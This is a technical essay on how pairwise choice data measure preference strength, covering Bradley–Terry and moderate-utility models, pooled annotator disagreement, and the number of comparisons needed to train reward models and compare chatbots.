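The philosopher Patrick Suppes accepted that utility numbers only represent preferences, but he thought preferences also differ in strength and that choices can reveal by how much. Baccelli and Mongin defend this position for some kinds of choice but reject it for choice frequencies. Debreu's conditions concern only choice probabilities, so his theorem shows only that there are numbers whose differences rise and fall with those probabilities. Reading the numbers as strengths of preference requires the further assumption, which may be true, that people err less when their preference is stronger.

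Calling a scale unique "up to an origin and a unit" also assumes that choice probabilities depend on differences between scores. Bradley–Terry scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C mean that A beats B, and B beats C, 73% of the time. If we replace each score u with e^u, which gives 7.4, 2.7 and 1, and let the choice probabilities depend on ratios instead of differences, the predictions are identical. But A is as far above B as B is above C on the first scale, and almost three times as far on the second. Baccelli and Mongin therefore call such a scale only relatively cardinal, meaning that it is unique once someone has decided that differences, not ratios, explain the choices. For the same reason, choice frequencies could not distinguish Fechner's account of line length from Stevens's.

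The statistician L. J. Savage raised a further objection. A boy wavers between a pony and an ordinary bicycle, leaning slightly towards the pony. He also wavers between the pony and a better bicycle, leaning slightly towards the bicycle. Yet he chooses the better bicycle over the ordinary one without hesitation. If leaning slightly towards an option means choosing it 55% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that he will choose the better bicycle over the ordinary one only 60% of the time.

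These three choices alone are compatible with strong utility if the boy occasionally picks the worse bicycle, because a peculiar curve that stays near 55% and then rises sharply would fit them. But no curve fits once we add a second pony with a better saddle, if the boy nearly always prefers it to the first pony but wavers between it and either bicycle. The better bicycle beats the plain bicycle more reliably than it beats the plain pony, so the plain pony must have the higher score. But the better pony beats the plain pony more reliably than it beats the plain bicycle, so the plain bicycle must have the higher score, and no scale can satisfy both conditions. Ryan's 2015 paper describes a related failure as a major limitation of Fechner models. People rarely choose an option that is plainly dominated by the other, even when little is at stake.

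Baccelli and Mongin find it strange to attribute strengths of preference to someone whose choices are inconsistent, because that person may not even have a stable ranking. This seems too strong. An annotator who sometimes misreads an answer may choose inconsistently, but can still care a great deal about accuracy and know it.

Baccelli and Mongin accept choices between exchanges as evidence of strength of preference. Suppes and the mathematician Muriel Winet imagined a housewife who owns a toaster and a waxer and may swap either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. In choosing, she compares the two improvements directly. An annotator could likewise say which of two prompts should get its better answer if only one can. Baccelli and Mongin have less trust in choices between lotteries, where the scale may reflect attitudes to risk instead of strength of preference.

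Someone choosing between language models is choosing between lotteries, so a scale that predicts which lotteries people prefer is useful whether or not it measures a feeling. It is still unclear whether choice frequencies produce that same scale. The two scales agreed in Shuford and colleagues' experiment with four birthday gifts, but a harder test by Loomes and Sugden, which Ryan's 2019 paper discusses, gave evidence against this. If choice frequencies depend on differences in expected utility, then replacing a part that two lotteries share with some other shared part shouldn't change how often people pick either lottery, but in this test it did. Ryan notes that expected utility, the assumed noise or both could be wrong.

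### Reward models see most pairs once

Debreu's theorem takes the choice probabilities as known, but for most pairs of answers, a reward model has only one choice to learn from. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this with Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare chatbots. The Arena data cited in the paper had more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 chatbots, and each chatbot appeared in over 26,000 on average. A typical dataset for reward training has N answers and N/2 comparisons, so each answer appears once, but the number of comparisons needed to estimate N separate scores grows at least as fast as N log N.

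Reward models predict scores from features of the text, which lets them pool choices across different pairs. In the simplest version, which dates from 1973, an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features, and the weights are fitted by logistic regression on the feature differences between the two answers. For example, if 1,000 pairs, each from a different prompt, differ only in whether the answer cites a source, and annotators choose the answer with the source 730 times, the fitted weight for citing a source is about 1. The model then adds that amount to the score of any answer that cites a source, whether the prompt makes a source essential or unnecessary. The size of the difference comes from the logistic curve and from treating the 1,000 pairs as repetitions of one comparison, not from any annotator's report or any single pair.

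Modern reward models use neural networks that can learn when sources matter, if the data contain that pattern. Sun and colleagues proved that such a network will recover the true differences in reward as comparisons accumulate, if the Bradley–Terry model is correct and the true rewards vary smoothly with the features. Their guarantee weakens for pairs with choice probabilities near 0 or 1, so they recommend comparing answers that are fairly close in reward.

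Their account also makes the noise assumption explicit. Each answer has one true value, each annotator adds a personal bias, and the randomness comes from which annotator judges the pair. The Bradley–Terry model follows if the difference between the two biases has a standard logistic distribution for every prompt and every pair. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) likewise derives Bradley–Terry from a more general model by adding specific assumptions about distributions. These assumptions do not come from the data, and they are hard to check with one judgment per pair.

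Assuming standard noise means assuming the same amount of noise for every prompt, which matters most when developers compare reward gaps across prompts. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the zero point is arbitrary for each prompt, since annotators nearly always compare two answers to the same prompt. Developers can therefore compare only gaps, and only if the noise is equal. If annotators' biases vary twice as widely on politics as on cooking, the same reward gap stands for twice the value difference on politics. Choices within each prompt can't reveal this, although other evidence, such as response times, might.

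Sun and colleagues suggest also asking annotators to compare answers to different prompts. The Bradley–Terry model allows this, and it would link the scores for different prompts. They suggest it to improve accuracy, because annotators will often choose the wrong answer if two random answers to one prompt are usually similar in value. In their worked example, annotators label 67.5% of pairs correctly, and quadrupling the variance in value among the answers raises this to 77.8%. Answers to different prompts should differ more in value on average. But the calculation assumes that people can compare a recipe with a tax explanation as reliably as they compare two recipes, which is doubtful.

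### When the order is enough

Sun and colleagues also argue that a reward model doesn't need the sizes of the differences. Developers use it to find good answers, so any increasing transformation of the true reward should work equally well. Their requirement, which they call order consistency, is that an answer with a higher true reward than another must also get a higher predicted score. The Bradley–Terry model is one way to pursue this. Another is to train an ordinary classifier to predict whether an answer won its comparison, without showing it the competing answer, and use the log-odds as the score, as they do.

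The argument holds when the reward model only has to pick the best of several answers to one prompt. If a chatbot drafts sixteen replies and sends the one with the highest score, it sends the same reply whether that score leads by 0.1 or by 100.

Knowing the order of answers isn't enough to compare models when developers average over prompts. Suppose that model X's answers to two prompts are worth 4 and 1, and model Y's are worth 2 and 2. X has the higher average, 2.5 against 2. If the answers worth 2 were worth 3 instead, all the answers would stay in the same order, but Y would have the higher average, 3 against 2.5. This is the trade-off behind the impossibility theorem of Whitfill and Slocum, and it also arises when a model's answers to a single prompt vary at random. Skalse and colleagues similarly conclude that, for sequences of actions with uncertain results, an order over outcomes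 isn't enough to find the best policy.

Knowing the order of the scores is also not enough when training weighs reward against a penalty for moving away from the original model. Suppose the original model writes three answers equally often, the answers score 0, 1 and 2, and the penalty strength is 1. Under the exact solution, the trained model writes the best answer 67% of the time. Raising the top score from 2 to 4 leaves the order unchanged but increases that share to 94%. Standard RLHF averages over prompts and applies such a penalty, so order consistency doesn't guarantee that it produces the right result.

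Reward gaps affect how long training takes. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied reward variance, which is half the average squared gap between two answers drawn from the language model. When this variance is low, the model gets little guidance about which way to change. They proved that the training time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the variance, so gaps ten times smaller raise this lower bound by a factor of about 4.6. Multiplying every score by ten does not fix slow training, because developers usually normalise the scores. The problem arises when a reward model separates excellent answers from gibberish but barely distinguishes the answers that the language model writes.

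A reward model can therefore rank every pair correctly and still train a language model poorly. Razin and colleagues proved this for a simplified language model in which every answer has its own adjustable parameter. Training it with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training it with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. In experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, a learned reward model whose rewards had high variance sometimes gave better results than the true reward. The variance also depends on which answers the language model tends to write, so a reward model that works well for one language model may work badly for another.

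## When does choice frequency misstate how much a difference matters?

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 99% choice share always means a bigger difference than a 60% share. This can be wrong even when researchers have unlimited judgments of every pair. Some pairs are easier to compare than others, so people agree about them even when the difference matters little. Most datasets also combine the judgments of many people, so a share near 50% may come from people with strong but opposed preferences.

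### Similar answers are easy to compare

In Whitfill and Slocum's examples, a misspelled word and dangerous health advice both lead to nearly unanimous choices, but for different reasons. If two versions of an answer differ only by a typo, people can ignore the rest of the text because it is the same. Someone comparing two separately written answers has to weigh accuracy against length, tone and detail, so choices become lopsided only if one difference is large enough to outweigh the others.

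The **moderate utility** model, which the psychologist Henry Halff proposed in 1976, allows for this by dividing the value difference by a distance:

P(i over j) = F((u(i) − u(j)) / d(i, j)).

Here u(i) is the value of item i, and F is a rising curve, such as the logistic, that equals 50% at zero. The distance d(i, j) measures how different the two items are. It is the same in both directions, is zero only between an item and itself, and obeys the triangle inequality, d(i, k) ≤ d(i, j) + d(j, k). For a given difference in value, a larger distance brings choices closer to 50–50. If all pairs are equally far apart, only the value difference matters, as in Bradley–Terry. Thurstone's full law is another special case, in which the distance is the noise in the comparison.

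Suppose that F is logistic and that a typo lowers an answer's value by 0.46. If the distance between the clean and misspelled versions is 0.1, the value difference divided by the distance is 4.6, and people choose the clean version 99% of the time. If dangerous advice lowers an answer's value by 9.2 and the distance between the two answers is 2, the ratio is again 4.6. People again choose the better answer 99% of the time, even though the dangerous advice matters twenty times as much as the typo.

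*Moderate Utility*, by He and Natenzon, illustrates the effect of distance with a 1969 experiment in which prison inmates in Michigan picked the larger of two rectangles. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which had equal areas. The inmates picked it 85% of the time against the one with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time against the one with a different shape. The difference in area was the same in both comparisons, but the log-odds were 1.73 and 0.71. A later experiment showed the same pattern in preferences. Students at Caltech found a safe lottery and a risky one about equally attractive. They chose a third lottery, plainly better than the safe one, 95% of the time over the safe one but only 78% of the time over the risky one.

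He and Natenzon prove that the model fits a finite set of choice probabilities exactly when the probabilities are **moderately transitive**. Suppose i beats j, and j beats k, each at least half the time. Moderate transitivity requires i to beat k more often than the smaller of those two shares, unless all three shares are equal. If the two shares are 60% and 80%, i must beat k more than 60% of the time. Bradley–Terry and other models without a distance require at least 80%. The inmates' choices satisfied moderate transitivity but violated this stricter rule.

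One half of the proof is short. The value difference between i and k is the sum of the differences from i to j and from j to k, and the distance from i to k is at most the sum of the two distances. The ratio of value difference to distance for i and k is therefore at least as large as the smaller of the ratios for the other two pairs. For the other half, He and Natenzon construct values and distances that fit any moderately transitive data, using ranks as the values. So if A beats B 99% of the time, B beats C 51% of the time, and A beats C more than 51% of the time, the data fit a model in which the value difference between A and B equals the one between B and C. When distances can vary freely, choice frequencies show which item is better but not by how much. To learn more, a researcher has to specify what the distance depends on.

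### Choosing between phone plans

In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2024) calculate the distance by adding the advantages on both sides. If one phone plan is $10 better on its monthly fee and $6 worse on data charges, the value difference is $4 and the distance is $16, so the ratio of difference to distance is 0.25. If the plan is $4 better on its monthly fee and equal otherwise, the difference is still $4 but the ratio is 1, the highest possible. The ratio is 1 whenever one option is better in some respects and worse in none, whether it is better by $4 or $400. Doubling every advantage and disadvantage also leaves the ratio unchanged. If this account is right, choice frequencies reflect how one-sided a comparison is but don't measure how much is at stake.

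To test it, Shubatt and Yang asked 493 people to choose phone plans for a fictional customer. Participants knew how much data the customer used, so the cheaper plan was the right answer. Each plan had two to four kinds of charge. Everyone made 50 choices, including ten repeats, and had a 50% chance of a bonus based on the money saved in one of those choices. Across 662 pairs of plans, the cheaper plan was worth an average of $4.78 more in bonus money.

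At the highest ratios, where one plan was better in nearly every respect, participants changed their answer on about 5% of repeats. At the lowest ratios, they changed it more than four times as often. In *Similarity and Comparison Complexity*, an earlier version of the paper, Shubatt and Yang (2024) report that the share of wrong choices rose from 5% at the highest ratios to more than 30% at the lowest. Among pairs with the same ratio, the value difference did not help predict errors. A logistic model using the true value differences, which is the Bradley–Terry formula, explained 0.1% of the variation in choice rates between pairs, while a two-parameter model using the ratio explained 32%.

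The contrast is this stark partly because the value differences varied so little. In the pairs with two kinds of charge, the cheaper plan was always worth about $3.84 or $5.76 more. For choices between lotteries, a logistic model using differences in expected utility explained 54% of the variation, and a model using the ratio explained 72%. Both value differences and similarity therefore affect choice frequencies.

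Pairs in which one option is better and has no drawback are most like the typo. None of the 38 such pairs of phone plans had a choice rate detectably different from the average of the others, but with about 37 judgments per pair, the test could have detected only large differences. Among 1,780 such pairs of lotteries, about 19% did differ from the average. Applying the measure to chatbots' answers would be harder, because an answer's advantages aren't listed in dollars.

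### Pairs made by editing one answer

A developer can make a comparison pair by editing a single answer, for example by adding an error or removing a citation. The two versions are so similar that choices will be lopsided even if the edit is trivial. A reward model trained on both edited and ordinary pairs will then tend to exaggerate the importance of the edits. If Shubatt and Yang are right, comparing edited pairs only with each other doesn't solve the problem, because a single improvement has a ratio of 1 whatever its size.

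Comparing both versions with the same third answer is more informative than comparing them with each other. Suppose a separately written answer is as good as the misspelled one in the earlier example, so choices between them split 50–50, and the distance between them is 2. By the triangle inequality, the distance from the clean version to the third answer is between 1.9 and 2.1. Correcting the typo is still worth 0.46, but over this longer distance it raises how often the answer is chosen over the third one from 50% to only about 56%. A correction worth 9.2 would raise it to 99% if the distance stayed near 2.

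### Slight preferences and divided opinions

Similarity distorts choice frequencies even when one person makes all the judgments. Combining judgments from many people causes a separate problem. If 60% of judgments favour answer A over answer B, the log-odds are 0.41 whether everyone leans slightly towards A and chooses it 60% of the time, or 60% of people always choose A and 40% always choose B, with strong feelings on both sides. If each person judges the pair only once, the data can't distinguish the two cases.

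Asking the same people again shows whether a 60% choice rate for A comes from inconsistent individual choices or from firm disagreement between people. If everyone has a 60% chance of choosing A each time, a person gives the same answer twice with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. If opinions are firm, everyone gives the same answer twice. When the overall choice rate is 60%, the rate of repeated answers is 52% plus twice the variance, across people, in the probability of choosing A. A repeat rate of 82% therefore means a variance of 0.15, which could occur if five-eighths of people choose A 90% of the time and the rest choose it 10% of the time.

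This check is useful even when there is a right answer, as with the phone plans. If every participant had a 30% chance of choosing the more expensive plan, they would have changed their answer on 42% of repeats. At the lowest ratios, they changed it on only a little over 20%. Probably some participants were more prone than others to a particular mistake, or they remembered their earlier choice. Memory is a general weakness of the method, because people who repeat an answer to be consistent will seem to hold firmer opinions than they do.

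### What a pooled reward model learns

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model trained on pooled judgments ranks answers as the **Borda count** voting rule would, by the average share of choices each answer wins against the others. The theorem assumes unlimited data with every pair equally common, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Training then adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted number of wins matches its actual number. An answer with more wins overall therefore gets a higher score, regardless of which answers it beat.

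This can put the wrong answer first. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, and everyone prefers B to C. On average, B wins 70% of its comparisons and A wins 60%, so the reward model puts B first. Its best fit gives B a lead of 0.31 over A and predicts that 58% of people will choose B over A, but 60% prefer A. The result would be the same if the 60% cared intensely about getting A and the other 40% barely cared.

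Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from students. Most of these students are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose the information has a value of −1 for the 80% of students it annoys and 10 for each of the others. Its average value is 1.2 per student, but students choose the answer without it by 80 to 20, which gives a reward gap of 1.39 against including it. If its value to each low-income student were only 3, the average would be −0.2, and the choices would still split 80 to 20. They prove that no method using only such comparisons can always rank answers by their average value, however many comparisons it has. They also warn that maximising the average can be dangerous, because it favours people with extreme preferences.

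Pooling people's choices does less harm when their disagreement resembles the noise in Thurstone's simplest case. If people's values for each answer vary independently around its average, with the same distribution for every answer, the reward model ranks answers by average value. These conditions are unlikely to hold when income or politics affects opinions of one answer much more than another.

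Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested pooling on a dataset from Anthropic in which annotators judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a reward model trained only on the harmlessness data scored the harmful answer above a safe one 4% of the time. The figure was 52% after training on only the helpfulness data and 25% after training on both. Their own method predicts a range of values for each answer instead of a single score. In one version, differences between answers accounted for 53% of the variation in value on the combined data, compared with 89% for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone. The method therefore detected the conflict without a record of which instructions annotators had followed. A wide range could also mean that individual annotators were unsure, which only repeated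 judgments would show.

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue that pooling works better in practice because most pairs have only one label, and an answer that wins all its comparisons is then guaranteed the highest score. But this guarantee applies to the labels in the dataset, not the views of the population. In the example with three answers, if one randomly chosen person judges each pair, A wins both of its comparisons only 36% of the time. The paper suggests keeping only the majority's choice when pairs have several labels, which would put A first. This improves the order by treating shares of 60% and 100% as identical, which discards what the frequencies showed about the size of the difference.

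### One developer and two prompts

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm using only binary choices can always pick the best model. This holds even without disagreement, because the theorem concerns a single preference, which they take to be the developer's. Their proof uses two models that differ on only two prompts, with model 1 better on one and model 2 on the other. Two developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt, but one prefers model 1 overall and the other prefers model 2. An algorithm that sees only their identical comparisons must give both the same model, which is wrong for one of them. Picking at random would still fail one of them at least half the time.

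More detailed questions about each prompt would not help, because the developers in the proof agree about both the answers to each prompt and every lottery between them. Choices between such lotteries would reveal the relative sizes of differences in value between answers to the same prompt, but each prompt would have its own unit. Whitfill and Slocum show that if the developer's preferences meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, the values of answers add up across prompts. Adding them requires a unit shared by all prompts, which comparisons within prompts can't reveal.

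The theorem describes the worst case. If one model is better on every prompt, the comparisons are enough to identify it. A different binary question would also identify the better model, so the problem is not that the answers are binary. The developer could be asked to choose between the two whole models, or to say which of the two prompts should get its better answer.

### What noise could restore

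The proof also depends on developers choosing without error. Suppose instead that their choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with the same noise on both prompts. A developer who values the improvements at 5 and 1 will choose the better answer 99.3% of the time on the first prompt and 73% on the second. For a developer with the opposite priorities, these percentages are swapped. With enough repeated judgments from one developer, an algorithm can use the log-odds to measure both improvements in the same unit and pick the right model.

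The problem returns when noise differs between prompts. Suppose one developer values the improvements on the two prompts at 4 and 2, with noise levels of 2 and 1, and another values them at 2 and 4, with noise levels of 1 and 2. The ratio of value to noise is 2 in every case, so both developers choose the better answer 88% of the time on both prompts. If the noise levels are unknown, the original proof applies again, even with unlimited judgments.

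A rough limit on how much the noise varies would restore some of the information. Suppose the better answer wins 99% of the time on one prompt (log-odds of 4.6) and 60% on another (0.41). If the noise levels differ by at most a factor of three, the first improvement must be worth at least 3.8 times as much as the second. But the distances in the example of the typo and the dangerous advice differed by a factor of twenty. If the noise varied that much, these shares would not show which improvement was worth more.

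## How many comparisons does it take to tell a small margin from noise?

Researchers can only estimate how often people choose answer A over answer B, because they collect a limited number of judgments. Chance can make equally good answers look different or hide a real difference. The number of judgments researchers need depends on whether they want to know the size of the difference or only which answer is better.

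### The information in one comparison

Suppose that the Bradley–Terry model holds and A's score exceeds B's by d, so people choose A with probability p = σ(d). The **Fisher information** of a comparison measures how well its result distinguishes d from nearby values. To calculate it, take the logarithm of the probability of the choice that occurred and find how fast it changes as d increases. If the person chose A, the slope is 1 − p. If the person chose B, the slope is −p. The Fisher information is the average squared slope, weighted by how often each choice occurs:

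p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

This is 0.25 when choices split evenly, which is the maximum, and falls to 0.09 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%. Information from independent comparisons adds up. For n comparisons of the same pair, the standard error of the estimated difference, roughly the size of a typical error, is therefore

1 / √(n p(1 − p)).

With 100 comparisons, the standard error of the estimated difference between two answers is 0.20 if they are evenly matched, 0.33 if people choose the better one 90% of the time, and about 1 if they choose it 99% of the time. At a difference of 4, people choose the better answer 98.2% of the time. Measuring that difference with a standard error of 0.20 takes about 1,400 comparisons, 14 times as many as at a difference of 0.

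As in Thurstone's method, distances are hard to measure when choices are nearly unanimous. Two standard errors either side of a margin of 0 cover choice shares from about 40% to 60%, but the same distance either side of a margin of 4 covers only about 97% to 99%. So *Reviving the Classics* (2025), which uses Fisher information to choose which pairs annotators label, advises against pairs whose outcome is almost certain.

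### Size and direction

Comparisons carry the most information where people choose almost at random, but small differences still take many comparisons to measure because they need a smaller standard error. A standard error of 0.20 is excellent for a difference of 4 and nearly useless for a difference of 0.2, which could then easily be zero or negative. A standard error of one tenth of the difference takes about 10,100 comparisons at a difference of 0.2, 510 at 1, 240 at 2 and 350 at 4. By this relative standard, the easiest differences to measure are around 2.4, where people choose the better answer 92% of the time.

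Near 50–50, a single choice says very little about direction. Suppose someone has no idea which answer is better, but knows that people choose the better one with probability p. Learning the direction for certain would be worth one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. A single choice is worth

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, which comes to 0.53 at 90%, 0.19 at 75% and only 0.007 at 55%. At 55%, a choice hardly helps to decide whether the difference is 0.2 or −0.2. Yet 100 such choices all but rule out a difference of 1, and this is the kind of information that p(1 − p) measures.

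Xing (2026) proved in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that if the score difference is either d or −d, any method needs at least 3.24/d² comparisons to get the direction wrong at most 5% of the time. Halving d therefore quadruples the minimum. The minimum is 3 comparisons when the higher-scoring option wins 75% of the time and 81 when it wins 55%. At 55%, going with the majority takes about 270.

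Xing also separates pairs that are "hard because close" from pairs that are "hard because hidden", such as a sound answer and a fluent one with a subtle error. In the model, the score difference is the value difference multiplied by β, the annotator's attention. Each comparison then provides β²p(1 − p) of information about the value difference, so near 50–50, halving the attention quadruples the number of comparisons needed for the same precision. If annotators miss the error entirely, β is zero, choices split evenly, and more judgments won't reveal the difference. Selecting the pairs with the most even predicted split could therefore favor ones that annotators can't judge. For those pairs, giving annotators more time or better information would help more than adding annotators.

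### How many comparisons a test needs

Researchers usually use a significance test to decide which option people prefer. They assume that people have no preference, and reject that assumption if a result at least as lopsided as theirs would then occur less than 5% of the time. This 5% is the significance level, the rate at which the test finds a preference when there is none. The test's power is its chance of detecting a real preference, and a common target is 80%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) uses both figures in an example comparing language models' test scores.

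For a true choice rate p, the number of comparisons is approximately

n = [(0.98 + 0.84 √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]².

The 0.98 keeps false alarms at 5%, and the term with 0.84 raises the power to 80%.

| Share choosing the better answer | Score difference | Bits about direction per comparison | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.19 | 29 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.03 | 194 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.007 | 780 |
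| 51% | 0.04 | 0.0003 | 19,600 |

With 780 comparisons, an answer must win about 53.5% of them to pass the test, and an answer with a true win rate of 55% will pass four times out of five. With 100 comparisons, an answer must win about 60%, and the one with a true rate of 55% will pass less than one time in five. The smaller test therefore usually misses the preference, and it overstates the size of any preference it does detect, since a 60% share implies a score difference of 0.41, twice the true one.

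A nonsignificant result is therefore weak evidence that two answers are equally good. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, makes this point about comparisons between whole chatbots. Of 34 pairs with at least 200 decisive votes each in Chatbot Arena, six had a winner with 60% of the votes or less. The median winner among those six had about 57%, and detecting a preference of that size with 90% power takes about 500 votes. Small margins were more common in BigCodeArena, where people compare programs and can see them run. There, 41% of comparisons were within ten percentage points of an even split.

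These calculations assume independent judgments. If every pair of judgments has a correlation of ρ, perhaps because everyone saw the answers in the same order, even unlimited judgments carry no more information than 1/ρ independent ones. Lee calculates that detecting a rate of 55% with 90% power takes 1,051 independent judgments. A correlation of 0.0001 raises this to 1,174, and with a correlation of 0.001 no number is enough. Lee found almost no correlation in Chatbot Arena, where users write their own prompts and seldom repeat one. Correlation is a greater danger when a few annotators judge the same pair of answers many times.

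Repeating the same prompts also has limited value when comparing two models. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, drawing ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. It would fall to 4.2 if the randomness of the answers were the only source of error, but differences among the questions also add error. Choosing prompts carefully may not help much either. Lee proved that when every type of prompt is about equally informative, no way of dividing the judgments among types does much better than dividing them in proportion to how common each type is.

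### One label per pair

Most pairs in reward training get one judgment, not 29 or 780. MultiPref is an exception, with two experts and two crowdworkers judging each pair. But *ResponseRank* (2025) trains on only one of those four judgments, picked at random, "to simulate typical RLHF data collection". *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed the share of people who chose each answer, so it used three datasets: MultiPref, one with three to five annotators per pair, and one in which reward models voted in place of people.

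Four or five judgments are too few to pass the test for a single pair, even if they all agree. Five people with no preference will all choose the same answer 6% of the time, so the minimum is six unanimous judgments.

Collecting enough judgments for every pair would be expensive. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) estimates that each annotated pair costs $0.10 to $0.70, and its team of fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week. At those rates, detecting a 55% preference between two answers would cost $78 to $546 and take at least a quarter of the team's weekly output. Detecting a 51% preference would cost roughly $2,000 to $14,000 and take seven to ten weeks.

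### Learning from many pairs at once

Reward models need far fewer judgments of each pair because they pool similar pairs. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs that differed only in whether an answer cited a source, the estimated weight of about 1 has a standard error of 0.07, the same as for 1,000 judgments of a single pair.

With several features, each comparison helps determine only one combination of their weights. In Liu and colleagues' general formula, a comparison adds p(1 − p)xxᵀ to the information about the weights, where x is the list of differences between the two answers' features. If every answer that cites a source is also one paragraph longer than its rival, the data determine the sum of the weights for sources and for an extra paragraph, but not each weight separately. Real reward models have far more features. LLaMA 7B, a fairly small language model, represents each answer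 with 4,096 numbers, so pairs would have to differ in 4,096 independent ways to determine every weight.

### What training recovers when the model is wrong

Pooling relies on the Bradley–Terry model. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved that minimising the standard loss also minimises the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true choice probabilities and the predicted ones, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If the model is wrong, so that no scores reproduce all the true probabilities, training finds the scores that come closest by this weighted average. Showing annotators a different mix of pairs changes the weights, so it can change the scores even if nobody's preferences change.

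One simulation used choices that no Bradley–Terry scores could reproduce. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the typical error in the estimated scores, measured against the closest possible scores, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. But the predicted choice probabilities still missed the true ones by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 points in a simulation where the Bradley–Terry model was correct.

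The best-fitting scores can put answers in the wrong order. In an example based on Xing's, A is better than B, and B is better than C, but the annotator pays close attention only when comparing B with C. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time. The best-fitting scores put B first, because B wins 64% of its comparisons on average and A only 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that pooling the choices of people who disagree can cause the same reversal, but here a single annotator's uneven attention causes it.

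Departures from the model seem to be small when people compare whole chatbots. Xing examined 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 74 pairs and looked for cycles in which the leads did not add up, such as when A's lead over B plus B's lead over C differed from A's lead over C. The votes contained more of these inconsistencies than chance would produce (p = 0.008), but the best Bradley–Terry scores lost only about 0.001 bits per vote after an allowance for chance. Possible causes include uneven attention and differences between users or prompts.

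Pukdee and colleagues also describe a way of constructing pairs that guarantees the Bradley–Terry model will fit. For each prompt, a developer draws the preferred answer from one source and the rejected answer independently from another. An answer's score is then the natural logarithm of how many times more often the first source produces it than the second. An answer that the first source produces ten times as often gets a score of 2.3, regardless of how much anyone values it. A perfect fit therefore doesn't prove that the scores measure value. Making the preferred answer by editing the rejected one breaks the independence, so Pukdee and colleagues warn that the model may not fit such pairs.

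### Small margins and poor coverage

Even when the Bradley–Terry model is correct, a reward model needs more data to order small-margin pairs. Pukdee and colleagues derived a lower bound on its accuracy, the share of test pairs it puts in the right order. The order is certain to be right if the error in the estimated gap is smaller than the true gap. For any threshold k, the bound is

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a true gap of at least k) − D × C / (k²λ).

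C shrinks as comparisons accumulate and is larger for more flexible reward models. D is a constant, and λ is the connectivity of the training data. Lowering k counts more pairs as safe, but halving it quadruples the amount subtracted, so the best guarantee comes from the k that best balances the two effects. The theorem doesn't give a value for D, so the formula shows which factors matter but can't be used to calculate how many comparisons a developer should buy.

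Connectivity measures how well the training pairs cover the distinctions that matter in the test. It is low when two reward models can score the test answers very differently but produce almost the same gap for every training pair, because the training data then provide little evidence about which model is right. For a fixed list of items, connectivity is zero if the items can be split into two groups with no comparisons between them.

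Pukdee and colleagues tested both factors in simulations with 16 items. In one, they spaced the true scores evenly without changing their order, so that no two were very close. This made the reward model more accurate, but the advantage shrank as the number of comparisons grew. In another, they multiplied all the true scores by a constant to make the gaps larger or smaller, and chose the rejected answers to increase connectivity. Higher connectivity improved accuracy when the gaps were large but made no difference when they were small, because each choice was then too close to a coin toss. They conclude that no improvement in connectivity can compensate for margins that are too small. More comparisons presumably could, as they did in the first simulation.

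They then trained four simple reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different public dataset. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasise safety, SHP comes from Reddit votes, and UltraFeedback covers general instructions. They tested all four models on the same UltraFeedback pairs, which another reward model had labelled.

| Training data | Reward gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
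| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP produced the smallest gaps but beat both safety datasets, which fits its much higher connectivity to the test. UltraFeedback had lower connectivity than SHP but larger gaps, and performed best. This agrees with the theory, but four datasets that differ in many other ways are weak evidence, and the model trained on UltraFeedback had an advantage because the test was made from the same kind of data.

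The gaps also may not resemble the true ones, because they come from the trained models. If the gaps are log-odds, a gap of 9 means people would choose the other answer about once in 8,000 comparisons. Yet these models put 18 to 26% of the test pairs in the wrong order.

### Adding more raters

A developer who wants to know about a particular pair still has to ask several people. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) measured how much each additional rater helps. The study used 100 prompts, each with two chatbot answers presented as either text or audio, and included responses from 94 of the people recruited to judge them. Participants rated each answer on a slider from 1 to 100, then chose one or declared a tie. Each answer received about nine ratings in each format.

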